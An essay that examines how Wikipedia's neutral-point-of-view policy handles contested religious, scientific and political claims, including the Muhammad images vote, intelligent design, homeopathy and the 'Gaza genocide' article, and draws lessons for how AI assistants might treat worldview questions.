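# Neutrality disputes at Wikipedia and among fact-checkers, and what they show about AI verdicts on religion, morals and politics

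## What it means to be neutral about a contested claim

For people who publish reference works, neutrality means describing a dispute without joining it. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Wikipedia, an encyclopedia written by volunteers, in 2001. Its "neutral point of view" policy, or NPOV, dates from February of that year and was the first policy its English-language editors wrote, according to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026). Risker adds that the policy already contains everything in a baseline proposed this year for all language editions.

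Professional fact-checkers and social media platforms later faced the same problem, and AI assistants now face it too. People ask them whether a religious teaching is true, whether abortion is wrong, or whether a government is committing a crime. People hold such worldview claims as part of who they are, so an answer affects more than one belief. An assistant gives a verdict when it states in its own voice that such a claim is true, false, right or wrong. Reporting who believes what is different, and some researchers have turned to Wikipedia to learn how to do it. For *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), writers read part of Wikipedia's policy and then tried to follow it as they composed example answers for a language model.

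### Four kinds of claim

How a dispute could be settled depends on the kind of claim. An empirical claim, such as that a drug cures a disease, can be tested by observation, so a good enough trial should narrow the disagreement. A classificatory claim assigns acts to a category, as when someone calls a military campaign genocide. Two people can agree on every death and every order and still disagree about the classification, because they read the definition differently or infer different intentions. Wales's complaint in Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) concerned a claim of this kind. A moral claim, such as that abortion is wrong, needs a premise about what people owe one another, which measurement cannot supply. Adherents of a religious or metaphysical claim, such as that God revealed a scripture, base it on testimony, tradition or experience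 that outsiders often do not count as evidence.

Ordinary questions are seldom of only one kind. "Does prayer heal the sick?" is partly empirical. Researchers can divide patients at random, have strangers pray for one group, and compare recoveries. The largest and most rigorous trials have generally found no effect on the patients, though the literature as a whole is more mixed. *Prayer and healing* (Andrade and Radhakrishnan, 2009) found reports of better outcomes, worse outcomes, no difference, and even healing that worked backwards in time. It concluded that the research had led nowhere. *Prayer, randomized controlled trials and healing* (Andrade and Radhakrishnan, 2010), a reply to a critic, said more bluntly that current scientific methods cannot test the healing power of prayer.

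Even specialists have trouble separating the empirical part of a contested claim from the rest. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, reviewed ten randomised trials of praying for other people and called for more research. Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Divine intervention?*, objected that the reviewers had mixed theological arguments with scientific ones and had overlooked problems in two trials that strongly influenced the result.

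The religious part of the question is whether God acts on such requests, and believers differ on whether a count of recoveries bears on that. *Intercessory Rote Prayer, Life Longevity and the Mortality of Roman Catholic Bishops*, a 2021 study, includes both positions. Prayer may have immaterial goals, which would make it misleading to judge it by efficiency, but many Christians do judge a prayer for the sick by whether health returns. The classification part is whether faith healing belongs under medicine, worship or pseudoscience. The moral part arises in cases like that of Kara Neumann, an eleven-year-old in Wisconsin with diabetes, who died in 2008 after her parents treated her with prayer instead of medicine. The state prosecuted them, and the case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

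The trials are highly relevant to what the Neumanns should have done but hardly relevant to whether God exists. An arbiter who treats the whole question as empirical may give a believer a true answer to a question she did not ask, while treating it all as a matter of faith leaves out what the parents of a sick child most need to know.

### How Wikipedia's policy works

Wikipedia's early neutral point of view policy, from about 2001 and 2002, consists of a short statement by Wales and a longer essay that Sanger drafted and other editors discussed and revised. Wales wanted text that supporters and opponents of an idea could agree on. He conceded that ideologues would accept only their own view, and aimed instead at "essentially rational people who may differ on particular points". The current version emphasizes that editors must cover every significant view found in reliable sources "fairly,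 proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias", in the wording quoted in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025).

An editor applying the policy first separates fact from opinion. The early text defines a fact as "a piece of information about which there is no serious dispute", and an opinion as one about which there is. By this definition, it is a fact that Mars is a planet, while the claims that God exists and that the United States was wrong to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki are opinions. The distinction depends on whether people seriously dispute a claim rather than on whether it is true, so the text allows for false "facts" that everybody believes and for true "opinions". A great deal therefore depends on which disputes count as "serious".

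Wikipedia's policy requires articles to state facts in Wikipedia's own voice, without saying who believes them, and to attribute opinions. Attribution turns an opinion into a fact about who holds it. For example, "God exists" becomes "Thomas Aquinas believed that God exists", which an atheist can accept as readily as a Catholic. Johnson and colleagues point out that "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" breaks the policy because it presents a fact as an opinion.

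Due weight is the share of space that each view gets. As a rule of thumb, Wales suggested in 2003 that editors should be able to document a majority view from standard reference texts and name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. He thought the view of an extremely small minority did not belong in Wikipedia, whether or not it was true, except perhaps in a side article. The early essay set weight by a view's standing among experts "or among the concerned parties". Editors now go by prominence in reliable sources, and the policy expressly excludes prevalence among the general public. The change matters a good deal for healing by prayer, since 66 per cent of Americans in a 2016 Barna poll said they believed, strongly or somewhat, in physical healing by God.

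Attribution without weight leads to false balance, in which a poorly supported claim appears equal to a well supported one. Editors' stock example is a sentence reporting that Simon Wiesenthal called the Holocaust a program of extermination and that David Irving disputes this. Both attributions are correct, but together they suggest an even contest, even though nearly all historians agree with Wiesenthal and only a tiny fringe agrees with Irving. The early essay's solution was for editors to present pseudoscience as the minority view and explain how scientists had received it, but still take no stand "qua encyclopedia writers". Some Wikipedians thought this too weak and wanted a "scientific point of view" instead of a neutral one. According to the essay, a full account of what scientists think makes such a rule unnecessary.

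Wikipedia's neutrality depends on the choice of sources. Wikipedians distinguish biased sources from unreliable ones. A government's website gives only the official line, but it is a good source for what that line is. Editors debate which sources count case by case, without a fixed list, and apply stricter standards to medicine. Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, describe the result as an impartial summary rather than impartial content. If the reliable sources are harsh about something, a neutral article will be harsh too. A critic of a draft of their guidance, writing in the Institute of Network Cultures' *How to Study Wikipedia’s Neutrality*, replied that this definition absolves Wikipedia and its host of responsibility for the very powerful picture of the world that they put out. The objection has some force, because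 a summary can match its sources exactly and still repeat their slant or gaps. Johnson and colleagues themselves note that Wikipedia can cover only what reliable sources have already documented.

Sanger, who left the project early, has become the policy's best-known opponent among the people involved in its history. The Signpost (2026), the editors' newspaper, reported that Wikipedia's community banned him in July 2026 for canvassing, which means recruiting sympathisers to a discussion. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger writes that neutrality is always relative to some range of views. A text may be neutral among Christian ideas of God but not between Christian and Hindu ones. The policy's words "significant" and "reliable" set that range, and people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable. So, on his account, an editor who settles the sources first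 has settled much of the dispute before writing anything.

Sanger's objection is hard to answer, but his remedy is weaker. He would have editors give competing views roughly equal space as a general rule, and call nothing false in Wikipedia's own voice unless agreement is universal. The early essay supports him on the second point, since it forbade articles to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". But it doesn't support equal space. It said that minority views need not get as much room as popular ones, and it rejected "equal validity" for repugnant views. Equal space is also open to his own objection, because he grants that the world has too many cranks for an encyclopedia to cover them all, so somebody has to decide which views compete.

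### Six norms for an arbiter

Wikipedia's policy combines several rules that another arbiter might use alone. Six norms cover most of the approaches to neutrality that encyclopedias, fact-checkers, platforms and AI companies have tried.

| Norm | What the arbiter does | Applied to "Does prayer heal the sick?" |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | Gives neither a view nor a survey of views | "That is a question of faith, and I don't comment on those." |
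| Attribute | Names who holds each view | "Many Christians believe that God heals through prayer. Many doctors doubt it." |
| Weigh by sources | Gives each view space according to its standing in reliable sources | Several paragraphs on clinical trials and one on doctrine, in a medical article |
| Give a verdict on the evidence | States a conclusion in its own voice | "Good trials have not shown that praying for patients helps them recover." |
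| Treat mirrored cases alike (symmetry) | Holds matching requests from opposing sides to one standard | The same wording for Christian prayer, Hindu prayer and a secular remedy with equally weak evidence |
| Say what both sides accept (cross-side agreement) | Publishes only what people who usually disagree both approve | "Prayer can comfort a patient and is no reason to stop treatment." |

These norms can conflict. The verdict in the table is accurate within its limited scope, but a believer may hear it as a ruling on God. The sentence about comfort would satisfy most churches and hospitals but not parents like the Neumanns, so the arbiter has to decide whose disagreement counts as a side. Symmetry also requires a judgment about which cases are alike, and a priest would not accept a clinical researcher's view that prayer and a sugar pill are.

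### Four tests

Whether people on both sides accept a norm, even when it goes against them, is a question of legitimacy, meaning whether they accept the judge's right to decide. This is separate from whether the judgement is correct. A football supporter can think the referee got a penalty wrong and still accept the result. Another can admit the call was right but refuse to have that referee again because he comes from the rival's town. An arbiter of worldview claims can also be wrong or lack legitimacy, and better evidence fixes only the first problem. Wales's original aim, text that opponents could both accept, was mostly about legitimacy.

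It is also easy to measure acceptance among the wrong people. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, followed 63 Wikipedia articles over time and found that they first lent credence to fringe views and later discredited them. He traced the change to early disputes over how to interpret the neutrality rule. Editors who were lenient towards fringe views lost these disputes, and many left or were thrown out. The winners then met less resistance. Agreement among the editors who stayed is therefore poor evidence that both sides accept the rule.

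A norm must also give readers an accurate picture of the evidence as well as the opinions. Agreement does not guarantee this, as the false "facts" in the early essay show. Sentences that are each true can still mislead together, as the pairing of Wiesenthal with Irving shows even more clearly.

The third test is whether an arbiter can apply the norm without first deciding the dispute. Sanger's complaint about sources is that Wikipedia's policy fails this test. Declining to answer seems to pass only after somebody has decided which questions are open enough to decline. No norm is likely to pass completely, so it is more useful to compare how much of the dispute each one requires the arbiter to settle in advance. A rule's wording is a poor guide to that. Steinsson notes that the Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules as the English one but lent credence to pseudohistory.

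Lastly, a neutrality norm has to survive organised challenge, because people who lose under it will look for its weak point. If the norm is to follow sources, they will fight over which sources count. If both sides must approve, some will pose as members of the other side or withhold approval from anything inconvenient. A norm of staying silent on controversial matters is easier to exploit, because they need only make a settled fact controversial.

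## Wikipedia on religious teaching and on rejected science

In 2008 Muslims petitioned Wikipedia to remove pictures of Muhammad, and in 2014 advocates of "energy" therapies petitioned it for more favorable articles about their treatments. Both petitions failed. The therapists wanted recognition as scientists, so they lost by a standard they had invoked themselves. Many of the Muslim petitioners had never accepted the standard that editors applied to them, and no evidence could have changed the result.

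### The images of Muhammad

The English Wikipedia's article on Muhammad contains several historical paintings of him, most of them by Muslim artists. In early 2008 an online petition called for the removal of such pictures, and by mid-February it had well over 100,000 signatures, many of them anonymous. Editors kept the pictures and rejected a compromise that would have let each reader choose whether to see the images.

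The two sides disagreed about little of the history. The Quran doesn't explicitly ban images of Muhammad. Some hadith, the traditional reports of what he said and did, forbid drawing any living creature, while others tolerate images. Most Sunni Muslims think nobody should depict a prophet, chiefly because a picture might encourage idolatry. Shia Muslims now tend to be less strict, and in Iran his image appears on posters and postcards. Muslim painters have portrayed him since at least the thirteenth century, but the pictures were never numerous and were almost always in books for private owners.

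The petitioners mainly argued that the pictures broke a religious prohibition and hurt believers. Sympathetic editors made another argument that needs no religious premise. They said that an article full of portraits gives a false idea of Islamic tradition, because Muslims have usually represented Muhammad by writing his name in calligraphy.

Editors who wanted to keep the paintings replied that the prohibition was not universal. They argued that removing the paintings would enforce one Islamic tradition against another, and that an exception for one religion might lead to more. Wikipedia has had similar disputes, including one over Mormons' sacred undergarments that Religion News Service describes. Above all, these editors cited the rule that "Wikipedia is not censored", under which offence alone is not a reason to remove something.

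The Arbitration Committee, a small elected panel that rules mostly on editors' behaviour, opened a case in December 2011 after years of argument without a consensus (Zhang, 2011, *Three open cases, one set for acceptance*). It had closed the case by early February 2012, leaving the choice of pictures to the community. But it qualified the favourite argument of those who wanted to keep the pictures, which was that Wikipedia is not censored. The arbitrators wrote that reminding others of this "will often be the beginning, not the end" of a well-informed analysis (quoted in The Signpost, 2012). Editors still had to use their knowledge of the subject to agree on whether a picture belonged.

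The community's vote opened on 20 March 2012. According to The Signpost (2012), it consisted of ten questions, with a short summary of Sunni and Shia views, and any outcome had to fit the rules on neutrality and verifiability. The paintings stayed, but calligraphy has the most prominent place, at the top of the article, and a few paintings appear further down. Readers can follow instructions to hide images on their own screens.

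This result is sensible as a matter of due weight, since calligraphy is the main tradition and painting is a real but minor one. A historian of Islamic art could defend it without saying whether God forbids images, but it does very little to satisfy a reader who believes that God forbids them.

Wikipedia usually handles religious disagreements by attributing beliefs to the people who hold them. A Hindu can accept the sentence "Muslims believe that Muhammad was God's final prophet", for example. This method doesn't work for portraits of Muhammad, because a page either shows his face or doesn't. Most editors see a painting as information about how some Muslims imagined him, which they can pass on without endorsing anything, but a strict believer thinks that showing it is wrong in itself. Similarly, a family that objects to a newspaper printing a photograph of their dead son will not feel better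 on learning that the photograph is accurate.

The rule against censorship decides this disagreement in the editors' favour. It expresses the moral position that spreading knowledge matters more than avoiding religious offence. That is a good position for an encyclopedia, but it isn't neutral between people who share it and people who don't. Removing the pictures would not have been neutral either, because it would have applied a religious rule to readers who don't accept it.

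The procedure also favoured keeping the paintings. Steinsson notes that when editors can't agree on a change, the article goes back to how it was, and the paintings were already there. He also reports that editors are disproportionately white men from the Global North. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether Muslims at large accept the outcome.

### Intelligent design and energy therapies

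Intelligent design is the idea that a designer explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. Its advocates present it as science. In the late 2000s Wikipedia's article opened by quoting their definition. By July 2026 its first sentence was "Intelligent design (ID) is a pseudoscientific argument for the existence of God."

Sanger (2026) published that line in *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia*, a list of supposedly biased sentences that Anthropic's model Claude compiled at his request. The complaint is that readers read the verdict before they learn what the idea is. Sanger checked the quotations, so the list is good evidence of how Wikipedia words some things. But he had asked for the two most clearly biased statements in each article, which makes the list poor evidence of how often Wikipedia is unfair.

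A participant in *Is the Wikipedia page on Intelligent Design biased?*, a thread on the forum Peaceful Science, answered complaints like this one by arguing that intelligent design has no testable hypotheses, so leaving out the word "pseudoscience" would be the real bias. Advocates also deny that they are arguing for God, and the same participant answered that the article cites some who equate the designer with God. Another comment pointed to the article's source for the label, a 2010 paper by Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*.

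The opening sentence labels intelligent design "pseudoscience", which goes further than reporting that biologists have examined its main arguments and rejected them. The label also implies that its advocates are imitating science, which is worse than doing it badly. Editors could leave the word out and still describe the rejection in full. Readers would lose a useful warning, but advocates would find it harder to call the article unfair.

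Mind Matters (2021), a site sympathetic to intelligent design, objected instead to Wikipedia's treatment of two of the movement's supporters. Wikipedia deleted its article on the palaeontologist Günter Bechly in 2017, soon after he voiced support for intelligent design. Editors also shortened the article on the engineer Walter Bradley, cutting his accomplishments and focusing on his part in the movement. The weakness of intelligent design as biology would not justify either change. The usual ground for deleting an article about a person is that too few independent sources cover them.

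Alternative medicine led to a more direct confrontation. The Association for Comprehensive Energy Psychology's 2014 petition, *Jimmy Wales, Founder of Wikipedia*, concerned articles on treatments such as the Emotional Freedom Techniques, in which patients tap on acupuncture points while thinking about what troubles them. The association accused "self-appointed 'skeptics'" of controlling the articles and ignoring rigorous studies, and asked for fair-minded referees. Signatories pledged not to donate until Wikipedia changed. The petition had 8,100 signatures by 27 March 2014, when Slate (2014) covered it, and eventually reached 11,352.

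Wales had already answered that Wikipedia would cover such work appropriately if its advocates could publish it in respectable scientific journals, with evidence from replicable experiments. He added that it would not pretend that "the work of lunatic charlatans" was the equivalent of "true scientific discourse". In *Wikipedia's Jimmy Wales Slams 'Lunatic' Petition For Holistic Medicine*, Szoldra read the insult as applying to all holistic medicine.

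The condition about journals is fair because it applies to everyone and a therapist can see how to meet it. The petitioners thought they had already met it, so the dispute was over which journals and studies count, and partly over what the studies show. Some trials have found that anxious people improve after tapping. Critics attribute this to ingredients that tapping shares with ordinary therapy, such as facing a feared memory. An article can report the improvement and still reject the "energy" explanation.

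Wales made a mistake by calling his opponents lunatics. In his early statement on neutrality, he had hoped for text that "essentially rational people" could accept despite their differences, and the insult excluded his opponents from that group. People may accept a rule that goes against them, but they are much less likely to if the person applying it calls them charlatans.

### How Wikipedia came to take sides

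Steinsson's study in the *American Political Science Review* shows that this way of writing developed gradually. The 63 articles he followed were on subjects that public debate had linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories, extremism or fringe rhetoric. They covered health, climate, gender, sexuality, race, abortion, religion, politics, international relations and history. He looked at each article's lead, the opening section, because it is the most widely read part and the most contested among editors. For each year from 2001 (or the article's creation, if later) to 2020, he took a stable version and placed it by hand in one of five categories.

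The article on homeopathy, which treats illness with extremely diluted substances, went through four of them. Skepchick's *Study*, a blog post about the research, gives the wording.

| Category | What the lead does | Homeopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Fringe normalization | Presents the fringe view as legitimate, without criticism | (none) |
| Teach the controversy | Presents an active dispute: A says this, B says that | From 2001: a "controversial system of alternative medicine" |
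| False balance | Stresses the critics' expertise, but gives the fringe side room to rebut | From 2006: "regarded as pseudoscience" |
| Identification of the fringe view | Stresses that the scientific community is overwhelmingly on one side, but still gives the other some space | From 2013: "considered a pseudoscience" |
| Proactive fringe-busting | States the critics' position as fact in Wikipedia's own voice | From 2015: "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" |

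None of the 63 articles became more favourable to fringe views, and newer articles tended to start in the more critical categories. The change made the homeopathy article more accurate. Large reviews of trials have found no reliable evidence that homeopathy works for any condition, and a reader in 2003 who learned only that it was "controversial" would not have known this.

To explain the change, Steinsson read the editors' discussions, the arbitration rulings and the records of sanctions, and sorted editors into pro-fringe and anti-fringe camps. Arbitration cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 led to sanctions, mainly against prolific pro-fringe editors. Experienced editors, many of them from the anti-fringe camp, then wrote guidelines on reliable sources (2005), fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008). In 2017 editors voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*,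 a British tabloid, as a source for facts, and over the next four years they did the same with 38 other sources.

These decisions about sources changed what editors could state as fact, though the wording of the neutrality policy stayed the same. Steinsson gives the example of a claim that the *New York Times* calls a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* does not. Editors once attributed each view to its newspaper. After they judged the *Post* unreliable, only the *Times* was left, and they could present its opinion as fact by writing "conspiracy theory" in Wikipedia's own voice.

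Small disadvantages then added up for the losing camp. Wikipedia limits how often one editor may undo other people's changes, so several editors can divide the reversals among themselves, while a lone opponent risks a sanction. Some pro-fringe editors fought on until administrators banned them, and others gave up. The rest adapted and might insist, for instance, that an article state the *Times*'s criticism of a left-wing politician as fact, which strengthened the practice they had opposed.

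Sanger's ban this July looks like a recent case of an editor who kept fighting. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports that he had proposed a group of editors called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity and told his 91,000 followers on X about the debate over whether to allow it. The editors objected to the recruiting, and 404 Media reports that the project and its goals alone would not have merited a ban. But the ban still has the same effect on which editors remain.

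Steinsson rejects other explanations. The elections and "fake news" of 2016 came too late to explain a trend already well under way. Newcomers had too little influence to cause it, and many of the earliest editors on these subjects were scientists or had advanced degrees. The outside sources also did not all move in the same direction on every subject.

A review in The Signpost (2023) pointed out that Steinsson had released his coding of the articles but not of the editors, so nobody else can check which camp each editor belonged to. The reviewer also doubted that the results would hold for other languages or for subjects less prominent in American culture wars, and objected that Steinsson had, with little justification, defined the camps partly by politics, putting liberals in the anti-fringe camp and conservatives in the other.

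The political definition is the most serious of these problems. Homeopathy has failed in trials, but no trial could show that conservatism is a fringe view. If supporters of both are counted as one camp, that camp's departure may have made Wikipedia more accurate about medicine but only more liberal about abortion. Had supporters of homeopathy won the early disputes, its critics would have left by the same process, so only the evidence from trials justifies the present article on homeopathy.

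### Where belief ends and evidence begins

Wikipedia editors describe religious beliefs and practices and attribute them to those who hold them. For historical and scientific claims, they follow modern scholarship and treat scripture as a primary source, which can show what a religion teaches but not that the events it describes happened. An editor interviewed by The Signpost (2013) advised colleagues to avoid the question of who is right and "just say what people believe". He said religious belief should be treated as neither fringe nor fact, "but somewhere in between".

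Some Wikipedia editors wanted to go further and exempt religious articles from the strict rules on verifiability, on the ground that nobody can prove or disprove the existence of a deity or the historical origin of a sacred document. The proposal never became policy, and it was a bad idea because it treated these two questions alike. Scholars can often date a manuscript and sometimes identify a forgery, even though no archive can settle whether God exists.

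In 2014 an editor on Wikipedia's fringe theories noticeboard suggested that subjects studied only in fields such as theology should be exempt from the rules on fringe theories, even if they involved paranormal claims (*Fringe theories/Noticeboard/Archive 41*). Another drew a workable distinction, replying that beliefs "clearly labelled as such" need no sceptical contrast, but that talk of proof should meet scepticism. In his list, Sanger objects that the article on creationism calls it "often pseudoscientific", on the grounds that a religious belief cannot be pseudoscience. That is true of the belief that God made the world, but not of the claim that rocks and fossils show the earth to be a few thousand years old, which some creationists have put forward as science.

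The line is harder to draw when a doctrine makes a claim about history. Christian creeds state that Jesus was crucified under Pontius Pilate and rose on the third day. Most Muslims understand the Quran to deny that he was crucified. Nearly all historians of the period, religious or not, accept that he was, so an editor who follows the policy reports the crucifixion as history and the Muslim teaching as belief. A Muslim reader may reasonably feel that Wikipedia has sided with the Christians, even though the historians' reasons do not depend on Christian belief.

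The same editor has less to rely on when writing about the resurrection. Historians can establish that Jesus's followers soon came to believe in it, but most don't try to judge whether God raised him, because their methods can't assess a miracle. Under the policy, the editor therefore states one half of a sentence in the creed as fact and presents the other half, the resurrection, as something Christians believe. A Christian who thinks both halves are equally historical will find this odd, but it follows what historians can and can't establish.

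Wording can blur the division even where editors apply it correctly. Wikipedia's article on Genesis calls the story a "creation myth". Scholars use that term for any sacred story of origins, true or false, and a footnote explains this. But as Sanger points out in his list, ordinary readers don't open the footnote, and most of them take a myth to be untrue. Editors already have a neutral word in the article's title, "Genesis creation narrative". Sanger also objects to the statement that modern scholars have "identified" two sources in the text, because this is a hypothesis. He is half right, since most scholars do see two separate accounts in the opening chapters but have argued for decades about the documents behind them.

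### The objection that the policy is secular

Some religious critics reject Wikipedia's rules on sources and neutrality for religious topics. World Religion News' *Wikipedia UnReliable Sources* argues that the rules are "impractical and unworkable" there because religion is by definition a matter of belief. According to the same outlet's *Top 5 Editing Conflicts in Wikipedia Pages on Religion*, believers want to cite scripture or religious leaders, while other editors insist on academic historians. When historians have priority, a claim that depends on revelation can appear only as somebody's belief, however many people hold it. Sanger similarly objects that the rule against false balance picks winners "regardless of how views are found in the general population", which he calls the reverse of neutral.

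The main reply is that the religions share no authority that could replace the historians. A Christian can't accept the Quran as a source on the crucifixion, and a Muslim can't accept the Gospels where they contradict the Quran. But both can examine an inscription or the date of a manuscript, and many of the scholars who do so are believers. The policy also bars atheists from writing in Wikipedia's own voice that there is no God.

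Deferring to each religion's own authorities would also reward whoever was best organised. In 2009 Wikipedia barred people using the Church of Scientology's computers, and some of the church's critics, from changing articles about Scientology, because both groups had been adding or deleting material to suit their side. A rule that gave priority to a church's own account would have favoured the editors using the church's computers.

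This reply shows that academic scholarship is the best common ground available, but relying on it is harder on some believers than on others. An Anglican who reads Genesis as poetry gives up nothing, while a creationist who reads it as a record of events finds her faith contradicted in Wikipedia's own voice. Where the evidence is against her, as it is on the age of the earth, editors can't avoid this without misleading other readers. They can do better on miracles, because historians who decline to judge a miracle have not found that it didn't happen. An article that explains this is fair to her, but one that lists only natural explanations implies a conclusion that its sources did not reach.

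## Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article

Editors had less to go on when deciding whether to call Israel's campaign in Gaza a genocide than when writing about homeopathy, where they could rely on clinical trials, or the crucifixion, where they could rely on historians. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines the crime as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or certain other acts against them, with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" the group as such. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so much of the dispute is about Israel's intentions rather than the casualty figures. Many scholars use broader definitions than the Convention's, so a sociologist and a lawyer who both say "genocide" may be making different claims.

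On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed at least 1,139 people, and Israel responded with bombing and an invasion. By November 2026 the recorded death toll in Gaza was at least 74,700. A United Nations commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars and several human rights organisations, including Amnesty International, have concluded that Israel is committing genocide. Israel denies this and says its aim has been to destroy Hamas and free hostages. South Africa took Israel to the International Court of Justice in December 2023. The court has ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts but has not ruled on whether Israel committed any.

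### The renaming of July 2024

An editor created the article on 29 December 2023, the day South Africa filed its case, under the title "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Editors debated a new title for more than two months, starting on 3 May 2024. According to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024), they chose among "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide".

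Supporters of "Gaza genocide" argued that it was the usual term in reliable sources and that scholars largely agreed with it. They compiled a long survey of expert opinion and cited a poll by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in which a third of Middle East scholars called Israel's actions genocide and 41 per cent called them "major war crimes akin to genocide". Most of these scholars thought the campaign criminal on a very large scale, but the poll is poor evidence of a consensus on the word "genocide", since two-thirds of them did not choose it.

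Supporters also argued that a title need not assert anything. Wikipedia has articles called "Extraterrestrial life" and "Birds Aren't Real" without claiming that aliens exist or that birds are robots. Opponents replied that "genocide" accuses a state of a crime, and that Wikipedia's own style manual recommends words like "alleged" when wrongdoing is asserted but not yet determined.

An uninvolved editor, called the closer, ends such a debate by judging the consensus from the arguments as well as the numbers. The closer here counted roughly 32 editors for "Gaza genocide", 26 for "accusation" and 23 for "question". Some had backed more than one title, and most supporters of either milder title could have accepted the other. He later estimated that about 31 editors favoured "Gaza genocide" and 27 favoured one of the two alternatives. He gave less weight to comments that simply denied there was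 a genocide, because they did not appeal to any policy, and he found a "rough consensus" for the new title.

The discount was fair under Wikipedia's rules, which require editors to go by what the sources support rather than their own beliefs. But with a margin of four, much depended on one volunteer's reading of the arguments. An editor who objected told Jewish Journal that "whoever has the numbers decides what the scholarly consensus is", because the side with more people looking will find more sources.

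At that time the article still opened by reporting that experts, governments and other bodies had accused Israel of genocide, which was consistent with the argument that the title asserted nothing. In a separate vote later that year, editors agreed to add Gaza to Wikipedia's list of genocides. Opponents pointed out that the International Court of Justice had not ruled, while supporters answered that the list already contained contested cases such as Darfur. Jewish Journal reported that the editor who closed the discussion discarded the argument that scholars were undecided. Some editors had accepted the article's title as only the name of a debate, but by the autumn of 2025 the article took a side in it. Its first sentence called the Gaza genocide the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people".

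Some editors saw a double standard in another title, "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Hamas-led attack on Israel". One called it "hilariously biased" to keep "allegations" there after dropping it from the Gaza article's title. An editor with experience moderating the subject replied that the titles could reasonably differ if scholars described one campaign as genocide and not the other. Both editors wanted like cases treated alike, but they disagreed about whether an accusation of genocide was enough to make the cases alike or whether the scholarship also had to be similar.

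### What the arbitrators regulate

The Arbitration Committee could not end these arguments because it has no power to rule on what articles should contain. Its fifth case on Palestine and Israel closed on 23 January 2025 with indefinite bans from the subject for eight editors, six pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israeli. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* explains that the committee was punishing conduct. The offences included repeatedly undoing other people's revisions, closing debates unilaterally, insulting opponents and misrepresenting sources. One of the pro-Israeli editors also received a suspended site-wide ban, which the committee could activate if it received a complaint within twelve months, as Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) reported.

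The committee also created a "balanced editing restriction", which an administrator may impose on anyone who concentrates disproportionately on the Arab–Israeli conflict. In any 30 days, at most a third of that person's edits to articles, drafts and their discussion pages may concern the conflict (Bri, 2025, *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*). The restriction is the same whichever side the editor supports, and an administrator can apply it without taking a position on whether there is a genocide in Gaza.

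Because the rule is impartial, it applies equally to a campaigner and to a historian of Gaza who wants to write only about Gaza. Editors can also satisfy it without becoming any more balanced, for example by correcting sixty spelling mistakes. In 2008, leaked emails appeared to show that a pro-Israel media group, CAMERA, wanted its volunteers to do something similar by editing unrelated subjects until they became administrators, and then using their powers against pro-Palestinian editors.

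Organised campaigns have come from the other side too. In April 2025 the committee banned two editors from Wikipedia for misconduct elsewhere on the internet. According to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025), the committee had reviewed a 244-page dossier on a chat group run by Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian coalition.

Conduct and content can't be completely separated, because an arbitrator has to decide what a source means before finding that someone misrepresented it. But what a source means is a narrower question than whether Israel is committing genocide, and people who disagree about the war can often agree that a quotation is false.

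A ban also leaves the banned person's writing in place. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, complained in October 2026 that nobody had reviewed the work of the banned editors. The title of its report, *Damage Done*, implies that this work did harm that has yet to be repaired. The League is a party to the dispute, and Wikipedia's editors voted in June 2024 to treat it as generally unreliable on the conflict. Still, it has identified a real consequence of punishing editors' conduct without reviewing their text. But if editors presumed that every sentence by a banned colleague was biased, they would be judging text by its author instead of its sources.

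Tech for Palestine replied a month later with its own report, *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), which accuses the League, members of Congress and others of a long campaign to pressure the encyclopedia. Each organisation says the other side is manipulating Wikipedia. The dispute matters more now because, as Semafor noted, AI chatbots get a large share of their information from Wikipedia.

### Wales's objection

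The administrator ScottishFinnishRadish locked the Gaza article on 28 October 2025 so that only administrators could edit it. Several news outlets wrongly reported that Wales had locked it, and Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) carries a correction. Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones (2025) point out in *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* that Wales had not joined the discussion by then and no longer had an administrator's powers.

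Wales was promoting a book about trust when Walter Isaacson asked him about the article in an interview for the television programme *Amanpour & Company*. He called it "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a very long time". On 2 November he posted a statement in a personal capacity on the article's discussion page. He objected that the article's opening and overall presentation stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide, a claim he called "highly contested". He wanted editors to separate the facts about conduct and casualties from their legal characterisation.

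Jimmy Wales also suggested a new opening for the article, which Ynet reports in *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*. It would have said that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. Supporters and opponents of Israel could both accept this as true, but it leaves out the scholars, on whom the editors had mainly relied, and doesn't indicate how many authorities are on each side.

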